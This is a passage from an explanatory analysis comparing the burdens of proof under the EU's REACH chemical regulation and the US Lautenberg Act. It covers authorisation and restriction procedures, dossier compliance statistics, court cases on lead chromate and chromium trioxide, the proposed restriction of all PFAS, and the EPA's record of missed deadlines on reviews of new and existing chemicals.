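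National authorities can go beyond the list through a second procedure, substance evaluation. Each year they divide up substances that raise concern, for example because their structure is similar to that of a known toxic chemical. They look at total sales by all companies, which partly makes up for the bands counting each company separately. For solvent X, the French authority might ask for measurements of it in workers' blood, which no annex requires. The authority must give its reasons, and it has 12 months from the start of the evaluation to finish or ask for more data. If it misses the deadline, the law treats the evaluation as finished.

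A company can also avoid a demand for data if it stops making the substance when it receives a draft decision. ECHA generally cannot then ask it for anything more. The substance goes off sale without anybody having to prove harm, but people who have already worked with it never learn what the test would have found.

### Authorisation: the applicant has to prove its case

Suppose a long-term study finds that solvent X causes tumours in mice, and officials classify it as a category 1B carcinogen, meaning they presume, mainly from animal evidence, that it causes cancer in people. The solvent then qualifies as a substance of very high concern. Substances also qualify if they are in one of the two highest categories for causing mutations or harming reproduction, if they persist in the environment and build up in living things, or if evidence shows they are of equivalent concern, as with some that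 disrupt hormones.

The authorities have to act first. A national government, or ECHA at the Commission's request, prepares a dossier showing that solvent X meets the criteria. If anyone comments and the governments' committee cannot agree unanimously, the Commission decides. At this stage, the authorities have to prove that the solvent is hazardous, but not how many people breathe it or how many will fall ill.

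Once ECHA has put solvent X on its candidate list, anyone who supplies a product containing more than 0.1 percent of it must name it to business customers and, within 45 days, to any consumer who asks. Sales can continue. ECHA periodically recommends some of the candidates for Annex XIV, the list of substances that need authorisation. It normally gives priority to those that are produced in high volumes, are widely used or persist in the environment. ECHA must also consider how many applications it can process, so the number of substances under the strictest part of REACH depends partly on its staffing.

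When the Commission adds solvent X to Annex XIV, it sets a sunset date, after which nobody may sell or use the solvent without an authorisation. There is no minimum tonnage. If the sunset date is July 1, 2032, the deadline for companies to apply can be no later than January 1, 2031, because the law requires it to fall at least 18 months before the sunset date.

An applicant asks for permission for a particular use, such as cleaning aircraft parts. It submits a chemical safety report and an analysis of alternatives. If the analysis finds a suitable alternative, the applicant must add a plan and timetable for switching to it. There are two ways to succeed:

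- **Adequate control.** The applicant shows that exposure stays below the level at which the solvent does harm. The Commission must then grant the authorisation. This route is closed to substances that persist and build up, and to carcinogens and similar substances for which nobody can determine a safe level.
- **Benefits and alternatives.** It must be shown that the social and economic benefits of the use outweigh the risk, and that no suitable alternative substance or technology exists. The Commission may then grant the authorisation.

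If solvent X damages DNA directly, scientists probably cannot set a safe level, so the applicant needs the second route. Suppose 100 workers clean aircraft parts with it, which raises each worker's chance of cancer by 1 in 1,000. The expected harm is 0.1 cancers, or €500,000 at an illustrative €5 million per case. If a refusal would cost the firm and its customers €2 million, the benefits outweigh the risk. But the application could still fail if a water-based cleaner did the job safely at a price the firm could afford.

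Under the regulation's preamble, reproduced by REACHOnline, applicants should "demonstrate to the granting authority" that they control the risk. For the second route, the law requires proof that the conditions are met but doesn't specify who must provide it, and other interested parties can contribute evidence on the benefits. In practice the applicant has the burden of proof, because there is no authorisation if nobody makes the case.

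ECHA's two expert committees, one on risk and one on social and economic effects, have ten months to give draft opinions. The applicant's comments, the final opinions and the Commission's draft decision can bring the total to about 17 and a half months. The law sets no deadline for the final decision. A company that applied on time may keep using the solvent until that decision is made, so delay after the sunset date benefits the applicant.

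An authorisation covers a named holder, a specific use and a limited period before review. The holder must file a review report, with an updated analysis of alternatives, at least 18 months before that period ends. It must also reduce exposure as far as is technically and practically possible, even if it already meets the authorisation's conditions. The Commission can amend or withdraw the authorisation if circumstances change or a suitable alternative appears.

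### Restriction: the authorities have to prove theirs

A restriction is any condition on making, selling or using a substance, up to a complete ban. To restrict the use of solvent X in household sprays, a national government or ECHA must prepare a dossier showing that the use poses an unacceptable risk. ECHA's two committees give opinions on the dossier. The Commission then decides, and the sprays stay on sale in the meantime.

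To restrict a chemical, the authorities need evidence of exposure as well as hazard, as the EPA did under section 6 of TSCA. But they start with more information than the EPA did. REACH directs national authorities to consider using what they learn from dossier and substance evaluations when preparing restrictions, and companies will have paid for most of the studies.

A single restriction can cover every seller, while authorisation deals with each application separately. A restriction can also cover imports that authorisation misses. A factory outside the EU can use solvent X to make a seat cushion without an authorisation, and the company that imports the cushion doesn't need one either. Restricting the solvent in finished goods covers these imports, which is why the regulation still allows such restrictions after a substance is added to Annex XIV. Under another part of the preamble, also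 on REACHOnline, ECHA should consider proposing a restriction where it finds that certain substances in finished goods pose a risk that nobody is adequately controlling.

The burdens and defaults at each stage are:

| Stage | Who has to persuade | Who produces the data | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below one tonne | Authorities, if they want limits | Nobody | On sale |
| Product-oriented research | Nobody at first; the company, for an extension | Nobody | In use by named customers for five years |
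| Registration, new substance | Nobody; the company files a complete dossier | Company | Off the market until three weeks after filing |
| Registration, existing substance | Nobody; the company files a complete dossier | Company | On sale until the 2010, 2013 or 2018 deadline, then off the market |
| Long-term tests from 100 tonnes | Company, that its proposed test is suitable | Company | On sale during the tests |
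| Compliance check | ECHA, that required data are missing | Company | On sale |
| Substance evaluation | National authority, that it needs more data | Company | On sale |
| Listing as a substance of very high concern | Authorities, that it has the hazard | Authorities, largely from companies' studies | On sale |
| Authorisation | Applicant, on control of the risk or on benefits and alternatives | Applicant | Off the market after the sunset date, unless a timely application is pending |
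| Restriction | Authorities, that the risk is unacceptable | Authorities, largely from companies' studies | On sale |

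## REACH in operation, 2007 to 2026

The last deadline for registering existing substances passed on May 31, 2018. By then companies had filed nearly 90,000 registrations, according to Citeline's *REACH Phase-In Registration Is Over. Now What?*, and ECHA counted 21,551 substances among them. The 2001 White Paper had estimated about 30,000. Some of the difference probably came from companies that dropped products to avoid the cost of registration, but because the 30,000 was only an estimate, the gap doesn't show how many products were withdrawn.

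Companies have kept filing since then. *ECHA releases five year operation report on REACH and CLP regulations* (2026), a summary of the agency's latest review by the consultancy CIRS Group, gives 18,911 first-time registrations and 45,189 updates between 2021 and 2025. On average, only 361 registrations a year were for new substances.

### How many dossiers fell short

ECHA's completeness check doesn't cover the quality of the data, so a poor dossier goes unnoticed until an official examines it. By the end of 2017 ECHA had examined 1,952 registrations. It reported that important safety information was missing "in the vast majority of cases", according to Food Packaging Forum (2018). The gaps mostly concerned effects on the unborn, genetic damage, reproduction and long-term harm to aquatic life. Some of the studies needed to fill them are among the most expensive that REACH requires. *Report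 REACH Evaluation* gives a failure rate of 70 percent for more than 2,000 dossiers covering 700 substances.

These rates may overstate the problem, because ECHA often picks dossiers that it suspects of having gaps. Two German agencies, the BfR and the Environment Agency, avoided this bias by screening the main dossiers for substances above 1,000 tonnes a year, whether or not they looked suspicious. In 2015 they reported that more than half of some 1,800 dossiers lacked at least one required item without an acceptable reason. Nearly all the others relied at least partly on waivers or predictions that a quick screening could not judge. The companies selling these substances had the most revenue to pay for tests, and their deadline had passed in 2010.

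A dossier may be deficient because the company left out a study, or because it borrowed results from a similar substance without explaining why they apply. The deficiency does not show that the substance is harmful, but it means the company's conclusions about safe use rest on less evidence than the law requires, and its customers cannot easily tell.

ECHA has since checked many more dossiers. JD Supra (2024), Bergeson & Campbell's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* (2025) and ChemLinked's *ECHA updates REACH evaluation statistics in 2025* (2026) give the agency's figures for three recent years:

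| Year | Compliance checks | Registrations covered | Substances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 301 | more than 1,750 | 274 |
| 2024 | 313 | almost 2,000 | 272 |
| 2025 | 214 | nearly 1,200 | 196 |

By the end of 2024 ECHA had checked 23 percent of all registrations, and 34 percent of those at 100 tonnes or more. Because one check can cover every company in a joint submission, those registrations covered only 3,200 substances, about one in seven of the number registered by 2018. At the average pace of the last three years, ECHA would need more than 70 years to check the rest. It does not intend to check them all in this way. It has screened every high-tonnage dossier to decide which ones need a closer look, so the unchecked dossiers in that group are probably better on average than the checked ones.

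In 2025 ECHA also looked at 13 dossiers from companies that had opted out of a joint submission, and almost all were non-compliant. The sample is small, but it suggests that some companies use the opt-out to submit less.

Between 2021 and 2025, ECHA sent 1,198 decisions demanding 6,693 additional pieces of information. It has had more trouble getting companies to comply, and CIRS Group lists a backlog in following up on decisions among the remaining problems.

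Companies seldom lose a registration over bad data. ECHA can reject an incomplete dossier, but REACH does not expressly let it revoke a registration because the studies in a complete dossier turn out to be inadequate. If a company ignores an ECHA decision, ECHA refers the matter to the national authorities, who can impose penalties. The substance usually stays on sale in the meantime. The "no data, no market" principle therefore works well against companies that file nothing, but much less well against those that file poor data.

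Many dossiers also go out of date. *Ongoing Dossier Updates Seen As Big REACH For Industry* (Hammon) describes a study that ECHA commissioned on the problem. The study found that some companies did not know they had to update their dossiers, some were unsure who was responsible, and many lacked the resources. Other companies do not register at all. In the five years to 2025, national authorities carried out more than 20,000 inspections in joint projects and found that 32 percent of imported mixtures did not comply with the registration rules.

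### What the law cost industry

In 2003 the Commission forecast direct costs of €2.3 billion over eleven years. Its 2018 review of the law estimated that companies had spent about that much or slightly more on the 2010 and 2013 deadlines alone. The final deadline covered low-volume substances with cheaper data requirements, but must have pushed the total above the forecast.

The overrun was small compared with the worst case the German industry federation had warned of, 2.35 million lost jobs, and nothing on that scale happened. The European chemical industry was in difficulty by 2026, but in a paper that year the Council of the EU attributed this to energy and feedstock costs, dependence on foreign inputs, and competition from firms that do not comply with EU requirements. The last of these involves REACH, since a company that pays for a full dossier can lose sales to an importer that does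 not.

Estimates of the benefits are less reliable. In 2021 ECHA estimated that the restrictions authorities had proposed between 2016 and 2020 would cost about €0.5 billion a year and bring health benefits of €2.1 billion a year. These figures came largely from forecasts in the proposals, so they do not show how many illnesses the restrictions prevented.

### Lead chromate and the doubt about alternatives

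Authorisation is the REACH procedure that requires the company to prove its case. Sweden and the European Parliament each sued the Commission because they thought it had granted authorisations to applicants who had not met that requirement.

Sweden's case concerned two lead chromate pigments, which give road markings and machinery a bright, durable yellow or red. The pigments can cause cancer and harm reproduction. DCC Maastricht, the EU agent of a Canadian pigment maker, applied to keep selling them for six uses in paints and plastics. It relied on the second route to authorisation, which requires that the benefits outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. The Commission granted the authorisation in September 2016.

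In *Sweden v Commission* (T-837/16), Sweden argued that suitable alternatives were already on the market. The Commission had allowed the pigments only where substitutes could not match their performance, and had told users to report later on why they still needed them. On March 7, 2019, the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, annulled the authorisation. It reasoned that if the Commission had established that there were no alternatives, it would not have needed to tell users to look for them.

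The judges also held that the Commission must examine what other companies and governments submit, as well as the applicant's own analysis. If more than negligible doubt about alternatives remains after that, the applicant has not met its burden of proof, and the Commission must refuse authorization. The Commission appealed (C-389/19 P), arguing that the lower court had second-guessed its technical judgment. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment on February 25, 2021.

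The pigments initially stayed on the market after Sweden won. The annulment sent the application back to the Commission for a new decision, and REACH lets a company that applied on time keep selling while it waits.

### Chromium trioxide and the missing exposure data

The second case affected far more companies. Factories use chromium trioxide to plate metal with hard chrome and to protect aircraft parts from corrosion. Chromium trioxide causes lung cancer in workers who breathe it. In 2015 a group of suppliers led by the German company Lanxess applied for an authorisation that would also cover their customers, at more than a thousand workplaces.

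ECHA's committees gave their opinions in 2016. The risk committee warned that the suppliers had measurements from only a small share of the workplaces, which made it hard to generalise about exposure. The Commission did not decide until December 2020, more than three years after the sunset date, and the plating continued throughout. It authorised most of the uses on condition that the holders collect better data for their review report.

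The Parliament, which had objected to the draft in 2019, sued. In *Parliament v Commission* (C-144/21), the Court of Justice ruled on April 20, 2023, that the Commission could not use conditions to make up for gaps in an application. An applicant has to supply evidence on exposure before it gets permission. The Court also found fault with the assessment of alternatives and annulled the authorisation for the main uses. It kept the authorisation in force for up to a year so that factories would not have to stop at once.

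In both cases the Commission had excused the applicants from part of their burden of proof. It accepted that a point was unproven, added a condition that someone investigate it later, and left the substance in use. The Commission did have a practical problem, though, because a supplier cannot easily measure the air in a thousand customers' workshops, and a single application on their behalf spares small plating firms the expense of making their own.

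Once the Court closed off that approach, the firms applied one by one. ECHA received about 230 applications for authorisation between 2021 and 2025, and nearly 90 percent concerned chromium(VI), the toxic form of the metal found in chromium trioxide. CIRS Group attributes a severe backlog to these individual applications. Officials have to read every one, but the applications describe real workplaces, so they probably contain better evidence than the suppliers' application did.

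The Court had enforced the applicants' burden of proof so strictly that the Commission asked ECHA to prepare a restriction on chromium(VI) to replace authorisation. If the restriction is adopted, a single rule will cover everyone, and the authorities, rather than applicants, will have to show that the risk is unacceptable.

Applicants also gain from delay. *EU delayed bans for dangerous chemicals*, a statement by the EEB, a network of environmental groups, reports that the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration by the Commission. The Commission was taking an average of 14.5 months to decide whether companies could continue using dangerous chemicals, almost five times the legal limit. The EEB estimates that the delays probably involved thousands of tonnes of these chemicals a year. This estimate is less firm than the Ombudsman's average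 because it comes from groups campaigning for faster bans.

### How long a restriction takes

ECHA received 14 restriction proposals between 2021 and 2025, eight from national governments and six of its own. Its committees completed 11 opinions in the same period. The Brussels Times' *EU to tighten restrictions on hundreds of hazardous chemicals* reports that the Commission has adopted 11 restrictions since 2022, covering hundreds of substances, with six more in the final stages.

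Each restriction is slow. The European Court of Auditors, which examines how well EU policies work, studied restrictions on PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances), a family of long-lasting chemicals that includes PFOA. It found that a restriction took about five years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU failing to protect consumers from ‘forever chemicals’*. G4Food's *UE nu a reușit să limiteze substanțele chimice toxice „eterne”*, a Romanian account of the same audit, reports that assessing the hazards of each PFAS before a restriction took another six years on average.

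A 2022 EEB study found that officials needed no more than three weeks to let a poorly understood chemical onto the market, around ten years to understand its dangers, and another ten to restrict it. The three-week figure matches the rules, which give ECHA that long for its completeness check. But the twenty years apply to chemicals that turned out to be dangerous, and most registered substances never reach the second or third stage.

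### Replacement by a similar chemical

When a chemical is restricted, a manufacturer that used it usually wants another that does the same job. The easiest replacement is often a closely related chemical, because similar molecules tend to have similar useful properties. The replacement may also be harmful in similar ways, but the studies that led to the first chemical's restriction do not count as proof against the second. Regulators call replacing one harmful chemical with another regrettable substitution.

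Because bisphenol A harms reproduction, the EU restricted its use in thermal paper, including till receipts, from January 2020. Some paper makers changed to bisphenol S, which differs only in the group that joins the two halves of the molecule. In January 2023 ECHA added bisphenol S to its candidate list of substances of very high concern, partly because it also harms reproduction. Similarly, PFOA's manufacturers replaced it with a related chemical known as GenX, which ECHA added to the same list in 2019.

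Each time manufacturers switch to a replacement chemical, the authorities have to start again with less evidence, because the new chemical has a shorter history of use, fewer published studies, and sometimes no registration. A five-year procedure also gives manufacturers plenty of notice to switch.

The obvious response is to restrict the whole PFAS family together. If 500 PFAS were on sale in the EU, proposing a separate restriction for each would take the authorities about 180 years at the recent rate of 14 proposals every five years, even if they worked on nothing else. The real number on sale is uncertain, but the family has more than 10,000 known members.

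Restricting a family of substances also has a drawback, because some members may be harmless, or useful enough to be worth their risk. Whoever defines the family decides how many safe substances go off the market with the dangerous ones. The Commission has moved towards narrower groups in at least one case. Szombathy (2026) explains in *Updated REACH Restrictions Roadmap brings Regulatory Clarity for PVC in Europe* that the Commission's 2026 list of planned restrictions replaces a broad entry for PVC and its additives with follow-up on specific groups of substances.

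### The proposed restriction of all PFAS

Much of the PFAS family falls outside REACH's registration rules. According to Boursorama's *PFAS : le bouclier réglementaire de l'UE présente "de nombreuses failles"* (2026), which reports on the audit, companies make or import most PFAS either in quantities below one tonne a year or as polymers, which are exempt. For example, manufacturers do not have to test PTFE, the polymer that coats non-stick pans, under REACH. The auditors concluded that the principle of "no data, no market" was largely ineffective for PFAS.

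Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden have proposed restricting nearly all of them at once. Mondaq's *PFAS In The EU* (2026) and Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* (2026) give most of the dates:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | The five countries announce that they will prepare a proposal |
| January 2023 | They submit it to ECHA |
| March to September 2023 | Public consultation |
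| August 2025 | They publish an updated proposal |
| March 2026 | The risk committee adopts its final opinion; the socio-economic committee agrees a draft |
| November 19, 2026 | The socio-economic committee adopts its final opinion |
| Early 2027 | Expected date of the Commission's draft law |

REACH gives the two committees about a year from the start of the consultation. They took more than three and a half.

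The proposal covers any substance with at least one fully fluorinated carbon atom of a specified kind. Mondaq's *RAC And Draft SEAC Opinions Support REACH PFAS Restriction With Targeted Derogations* (2026) explains that this definition includes more than 10,000 substances, and that the five countries excluded a few subgroups that break down completely. They excluded these because their argument depends on persistence. If a chemical never breaks down, every emission adds to what is already in soil and water, and the chemical is hard to remove if it later proves toxic. On that argument, the authorities don't have to show which illness each substance causes.

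The argument is weakest for fluoropolymers such as PTFE. The risk committee recognised that evidence was limited that they move through the environment, build up in living things or are toxic. It supported including them because factories release other PFAS when making them, and because their waste releases more PFAS. Those releases are a good reason to control factories and waste plants, but a less convincing reason to ban a finished fluoropolymer part in a machine, unless the controls prove impossible to enforce.

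German industry wants bans limited to compounds with a proven, uncontrolled risk, according to UA.News' *EU auditors criticize slow regulation of persistent chemicals*, which summarises Der Spiegel. This would spare harmless and indispensable substances. But for most PFAS nobody has the data to prove a risk or rule one out, and manufacturers generally have no duty to produce it. Unless lawmakers also required testing, the industry's rule would recreate the trap in section 4 of TSCA.

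The committees did not support an immediate total ban either. Mondaq's *ECHA Committees Advance Broad PFAS Restriction Under REACH* (2026) reports the risk committee's estimate that a comprehensive restriction would cut emissions by about 96 percent over 30 years. The socio-economic committee thought a full, immediate ban would probably be disproportionate because some uses have no good substitute yet. It supported a general ban with mostly temporary exemptions for particular uses.

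Greenberg Traurig's *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH* (2026) describes the committee's final opinion of November 2026. The ban would normally take effect after 18 months. The committee said the exemptions it had identified were necessary but might not be enough, and that it lacked the data to specify others. It recommended temporarily exempting every use in eight sectors it had not assessed in detail, including printing, machinery, military uses and some medical uses, until someone could decide whether a ban was proportionate.

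The burden of proof is therefore split. The authorities had to show that the family as a whole poses an unacceptable risk, and both committees think they have. In the sectors the committee assessed, a company that wants an exemption has a strong reason to supply evidence that it has no alternative, because the ban applies otherwise. In the eight sectors it did not assess, products stay on sale when evidence is missing, as they did before.

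The Commission is expected to draft the restriction within three months of receiving the opinions, and national governments will then vote on it. The exemptions are still negotiable. Enforcing the restriction will also require inspectors, and a third of the governments told the auditors that they made no targeted checks on the PFAS rules already in force.

### The revision that the Commission dropped

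The Commission announced in 2020 that it would revise REACH. According to El HuffPost's *La Comisión Europea entierra la reforma de los químicos peligrosos*, its aims included regulating whole groups of substances, dealing better with chemicals that disrupt hormones, and accounting for people's exposure to several chemicals at once. The Commission also planned to require registration of polymers, which would have brought many PFAS into the system.

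By April 2025, when the Commission showed national officials its ideas for revising REACH, both industry and environmental groups were unhappy. One idea was that registrations should expire after ten years, according to Mondaq's *REACHing For Resilience*. Companies would have had to renew their dossiers or lose their market, which would have dealt with outdated dossiers. ChemLinked's *EU Commission confirms to shelve full REACH revision* quotes critics, including the industry association CEFIC, calling the reform "absurd". The EEB, an environmental group, objected that the Commission's ideas included seven of CEFIC's ten proposals, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission’s proposals for revising REACH regulation* (2025). The complaints don't conflict, because the package combined simpler procedures that industry wanted with new duties that it opposed.

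On September 26, 2025, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an internal body that checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, gave the draft a negative opinion. It objected to the analysis behind the proposal, not to stricter control of chemicals. The Commission could have revised the assessment and resubmitted it, and in October the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, said officials were still studying the opinion.

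Roswall told a committee of the Parliament on April 27, 2026, that the Commission would not propose a revision of REACH. She said that companies and citizens needed certainty and predictability, and that reopening the law would not help. According to the Council's paper, a full legislative procedure would have meant prolonged uncertainty for an industry already under pressure, and the decision not to revise holds for the current Commission's term.

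Chemical manufacturers welcomed the decision. Environmental and health groups saw it as a broken promise and a lobbying success. El HuffPost cites Le Monde's finding that the Commission had far more contacts with industry than with health and environmental organisations in 2025. This shows unequal access but not why the Commission changed its mind, because some supporters of strict rules also feared reopening the law. Mediafax's *Comisia Europeană se pregătește să schimbe legislația privind siguranța chimică*, drawing on Politico, reports that pro-industry members of Parliament feared the cost of a full reform, while members on the left feared that the other side would use it to weaken REACH.

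The Commission still plans to improve enforcement and to amend the annexes, which it can do with the agreement of national governments and without a full legislative procedure. According to National Law Review, such amendments could still increase the data requirements for low-volume substances. The Commission appears to have dropped plans to require registration of polymers and to change the authorisation procedure. In June 2026 ECHA again reported incomplete data and late updates, and in November the auditors recommended faster procedures for PFAS. The Commission will have to deal with both under the existing law.

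## The Lautenberg Act of 2016 and how the EPA has applied it

The US Congress rewrote TSCA ten years before the European Commission gave up on revising REACH. President Obama signed the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act on June 22, 2016. The law kept the "unreasonable risk" standard and still did not define it, but it required the EPA to apply the standard to every new chemical and to a continuing series of existing ones.

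### Why industry and health groups both wanted a new law

Health and environmental groups had long doubted that the EPA had enough information to judge most chemicals or could meet the standard for restricting one. Yen and Bowers (2021) report in *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, a summary written for lawmakers, that members of Congress introduced at least one bill to amend TSCA in every Congress from 2005 until the new law passed.

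Companies had less reason to complain about a law that seldom restricted their products. But while the EPA did little, states could write their own rules, and a company selling nationwide had to follow all of them. Freedhoff (2026) says in *Testimony of Michal Ilana Freedhoff* that Congress wanted a credible federal program to avoid this patchwork of state rules. She helped negotiate the Act as a congressional aide and ran the EPA's chemicals office under President Biden.

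Under the compromise, the Act blocks many state restrictions on a chemical, but generally only after the EPA has evaluated it and either cleared or regulated it. Industry therefore gets uniform rules only if the EPA finishes its work, which gave companies their own reason to want deadlines. Most long-standing state rules survive, and states can ask for waivers. Before becoming the 59th and 60th senators to support the bill, Senators Markey and Durbin insisted that companies also pay fees toward the EPA's work. The bill became law with near-unanimous support.

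### The old and new texts compared

| Subject | 1976 Act | After 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering tests (section 4) | By formal rule, after a finding of possible risk or substantial exposure | By order, if the EPA finds possible risk or needs the information for a review |
| New chemicals (section 5) | Production could start after 90 days unless the EPA acted | Production cannot start until the EPA makes a finding |
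| Existing chemicals (section 6) | No general duty to evaluate, no timetable | The EPA must evaluate high-priority chemicals by set deadlines, and start another whenever it finishes one |
| Judging whether a risk is unreasonable | Costs and benefits counted | Costs and other non-risk factors excluded |
| Choosing a restriction | The "least burdensome" one that protects adequately | One that removes the unreasonable risk, after considering costs |
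| Fees | At most $2,500 for a notice | Fees that recover part of the EPA's costs, under an authority that expires unless Congress renews it |

The Lautenberg Act removed much of the barrier to testing in section 4 of the 1976 Act. The EPA can now require tests that are "necessary" to review a new chemical or evaluate an existing one, without first showing that the chemical may be dangerous. It must explain why it needs the data and why it chose an order instead of a rule, and it must normally begin with cheap screening tests.

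The Act still requires much less of companies than REACH does. The EPA may also order tests to decide whether a chemical deserves evaluation, and it must label the chemical a high or low priority within 90 days of receiving the results. But the Act forbids the EPA to use that power to set "a minimum information requirement of broader applicability". No American company has to file a standard set of data merely because it sells a chemical, as a European company must from one tonne a year.

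For a new chemical, the EPA now has to reach one of three conclusions. If the chemical presents an unreasonable risk, the agency must act against it. If it may present one, or the information is insufficient to judge, the agency must issue an order that limits the chemical. The company can go ahead without restrictions only if the chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk." If the decision is late, the company can no longer go ahead without it.

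This was a bigger change than Congress had been told to expect. The EPA had told the negotiators that the new-chemicals provisions would merely put existing practice into law. When Freedhoff later joined the agency, she learned that before 2016 it had formally assessed the risks of only about 20 percent of new chemicals. Some of the rest had looked safe after a quick check, but for others the 90-day deadline had passed before officials knew enough. The Act therefore required about five times as many formal assessments for the same number of notices, and kept the same deadline.

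The Act sets deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals. The EPA takes nine to twelve months to decide whether a chemical is a high priority, then has six months to publish the scope of its evaluation. It must finish the evaluation within three years of starting it, with a possible six-month extension. If it finds an unreasonable risk, it must propose a rule within one year of that finding and issue the final rule within two. It can extend these deadlines too, but all the extensions together cannot exceed two years.

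Excluding costs from the finding of risk would have changed the 1991 argument over asbestos pipe. Under the old Act, the high cost of a ban for each life it saved helped decide whether the risk from pipe was unreasonable. Under the new Act, the EPA decides this from the danger alone, including the danger to heavily exposed or unusually susceptible groups, such as workers and pregnant women. It considers cost afterwards, when it decides how to restrict the pipe and how much time to give its makers to stop making it.

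### Which burdens moved

The burden of proof for existing chemicals stayed with the EPA. A chemical remains on sale until the agency has found an unreasonable risk and issued a rule, and it must still support that rule with substantial evidence if someone sues. Congress changed how much the agency has to prove and whether it can choose not to assess a chemical's risk.

The requirement of substantial evidence can also count against a rule that is too lenient. The Act required the EPA to act quickly on certain persistent chemicals, and one of the resulting rules covered decaBDE, a flame retardant. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit sent that rule back to the agency because the EPA lacked substantial evidence for leaving some routes of exposure unregulated, according to National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026).

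The Lautenberg Act reversed the default for new chemicals, which now stay off the market unless the EPA acts, and shifted most of the burden of proof to the company. The EPA still makes the finding, but if it has too little evidence to do so, it must restrict the chemical, so missing evidence counts against the company. The EPA's order typically still allows production under conditions.

The Lautenberg Act shifted the burden of producing data least. Companies must run tests when the EPA orders them to, and the agency no longer needs signs of harm to issue an order. But it still has to identify the missing data, justify the test and write a separate order for each chemical or group of chemicals.

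### Evaluations and rules for existing chemicals

In December 2016, the EPA began evaluating a first set of ten chemicals, including asbestos and the solvent methylene chloride. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that the agency published the scopes of those evaluations on time and then missed all but one of the later deadlines. The EPA began evaluating a second set of 20 chemicals in December 2019. Even with the six-month extension, those evaluations were due by June 2023, but in mid-2026 the EPA was still publishing drafts for some of them. A court has ordered it to complete ten final evaluations by December 31, 2026.

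The delays grew under the second Trump administration. Freedhoff told the Senate in March 2026 that in the previous year the EPA had neither proposed nor issued a section 6 rule for any chemical whose evaluation was complete. It had not even published draft scopes for five evaluations whose final scopes were nine months overdue. By mid-2026 it owed final rules on three chemicals and proposed rules on fourteen more.

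Industry has received little of the regulatory uniformity across states that it negotiated for. Freedhoff said that states remained free to regulate 35 of the 40 existing chemicals then under some form of review because the EPA had missed its deadlines.

The Act did produce restrictions, though. In 2024 the EPA issued final rules on five of the first ten chemicals: chrysotile asbestos, methylene chloride, and the solvents trichloroethylene, perchloroethylene and carbon tetrachloride. It had restricted the same number of substances under section 6 between 1976 and 2016. But the Fifth Circuit struck down the methylene chloride rule in September 2026, and the EPA plans to amend those on perchloroethylene and carbon tetrachloride.

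Chrysotile was the only form of asbestos that US companies were still importing. By 2024 most of it went to chlorine manufacturers, who use it in the diaphragms that separate chemicals inside their production cells. The EPA's rule banned imports for this purpose as soon as it took effect in May 2024. It gave sellers of replacement brakes and other friction products about six months, and users of most sheet gaskets two years. Chlorine plants had at least five years to convert, and a company converting several plants to newer membrane technology could take up to twelve years for the last of them. The rule did not cover asbestos already in buildings.

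This target was narrower than the near-total ban of 1989, and the agency no longer had to show that each milder measure would fail. Cost still affected the deadlines. Chlorine plants are expensive to convert, and cities use chlorine to purify drinking water, so the agency gave these plants more time.

In June 2025 the EPA told the Fifth Circuit, which was hearing a challenge to the ban, that it intended to reconsider the rule, which would take about 30 months. Health groups protested, and in July the agency dropped the plan. The EPA had begun its evaluation in December 2016 and taken more than seven years to issue the ban, slightly longer than the Act allows even with every extension.

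### Reviews of new chemicals

The EPA usually misses the 90-day limit for new chemicals. GAO found that the agency typically met the limit less than 10 percent of the time in reviews completed from 2017 to 2022. In an August 2026 survey by the trade group SOCMA (2026), more than 60 percent of respondents reported reviews lasting over a year, and 70 percent said they had canceled projects because of regulatory delays. SOCMA was campaigning for faster reviews, and companies with long waits had the most reason to respond, but GAO's figure shows that long reviews are common.

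Most reviews end in restrictions. Engler (2026), in *Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler*, compiled figures on premanufacture notices from the EPA's records. His percentages also give the approximate number of chemicals that the agency cleared without restrictions each year:

| Year | Determinations | Cleared without restrictions | Share with restrictions | Notices withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
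| 2017 | 324 | about 39 | 88% | 113 |
| 2018 | 206 | about 25 | 88% | 69 |
| 2019 | 293 | about 56 | 81% | 43 |
| 2020 | 235 | about 24 | 90% | 41 |
| 2021 | 87 | about 28 | 68% | 56 |
| 2022 | 96 | about 5 | 95% | 17 |
| 2023 | 101 | about 10 | 90% | 32 |
| 2024 | 144 | about 13 | 91% | 21 |
| 2025 | 89 | about 10 | 89% | 27 |

Before the Act, about 11 percent of new chemicals led to some action to reduce risk, including withdrawals, by GAO's count. That share has since risen, partly because the Act itself requires the EPA to issue an order in cases where it could once let the review period expire.

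Companies have also filed far fewer notices. By Engler's count, the EPA usually received at least 600 a year before 2016, but only 437 in fiscal year 2017 and 156 in fiscal year 2025. Reports that a company had started making or importing a new chemical fell from 364 in 2015 to 42 in 2025. The timing suggests the law contributed, but the figures do not show how much of the decline it caused. Higher fees and the movement of chemical manufacturing to Asia would also have reduced filings.

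A fall in new chemicals can harm health as well as business. At a Senate hearing covered by The New Lede's *Senate hearing exposes divide over chemical safety law* (2025), an industry witness, Huntsman, said that the vast majority of new chemistry replaces older, potentially harmful substances. If so, delaying a new chemical usually keeps an older one in use, and most older chemicals entered the inventory without any safety review. Neither side of the debate has measured how often the new chemical is safer.

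### Unclear standards or too few staff

Engler spent 17 years as an EPA chemist and now works for Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm that represents companies seeking approval. He testified on behalf of a coalition that the firm set up to seek changes in the program. He traces the trouble to two phrases in the Act, which tells the EPA to consider uses that are "reasonably foreseen" and to restrict any chemical that "may present" an unreasonable risk, but does not say how likely the use or the risk has to be.

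He says the EPA resolves the doubt in the strictest way. Unless a chemical has low hazard for both health and the environment, officials conclude that someone might one day use it in a way that exceeds a safe level. They then restrict it even if their own assessment found no risk in the company's intended use.

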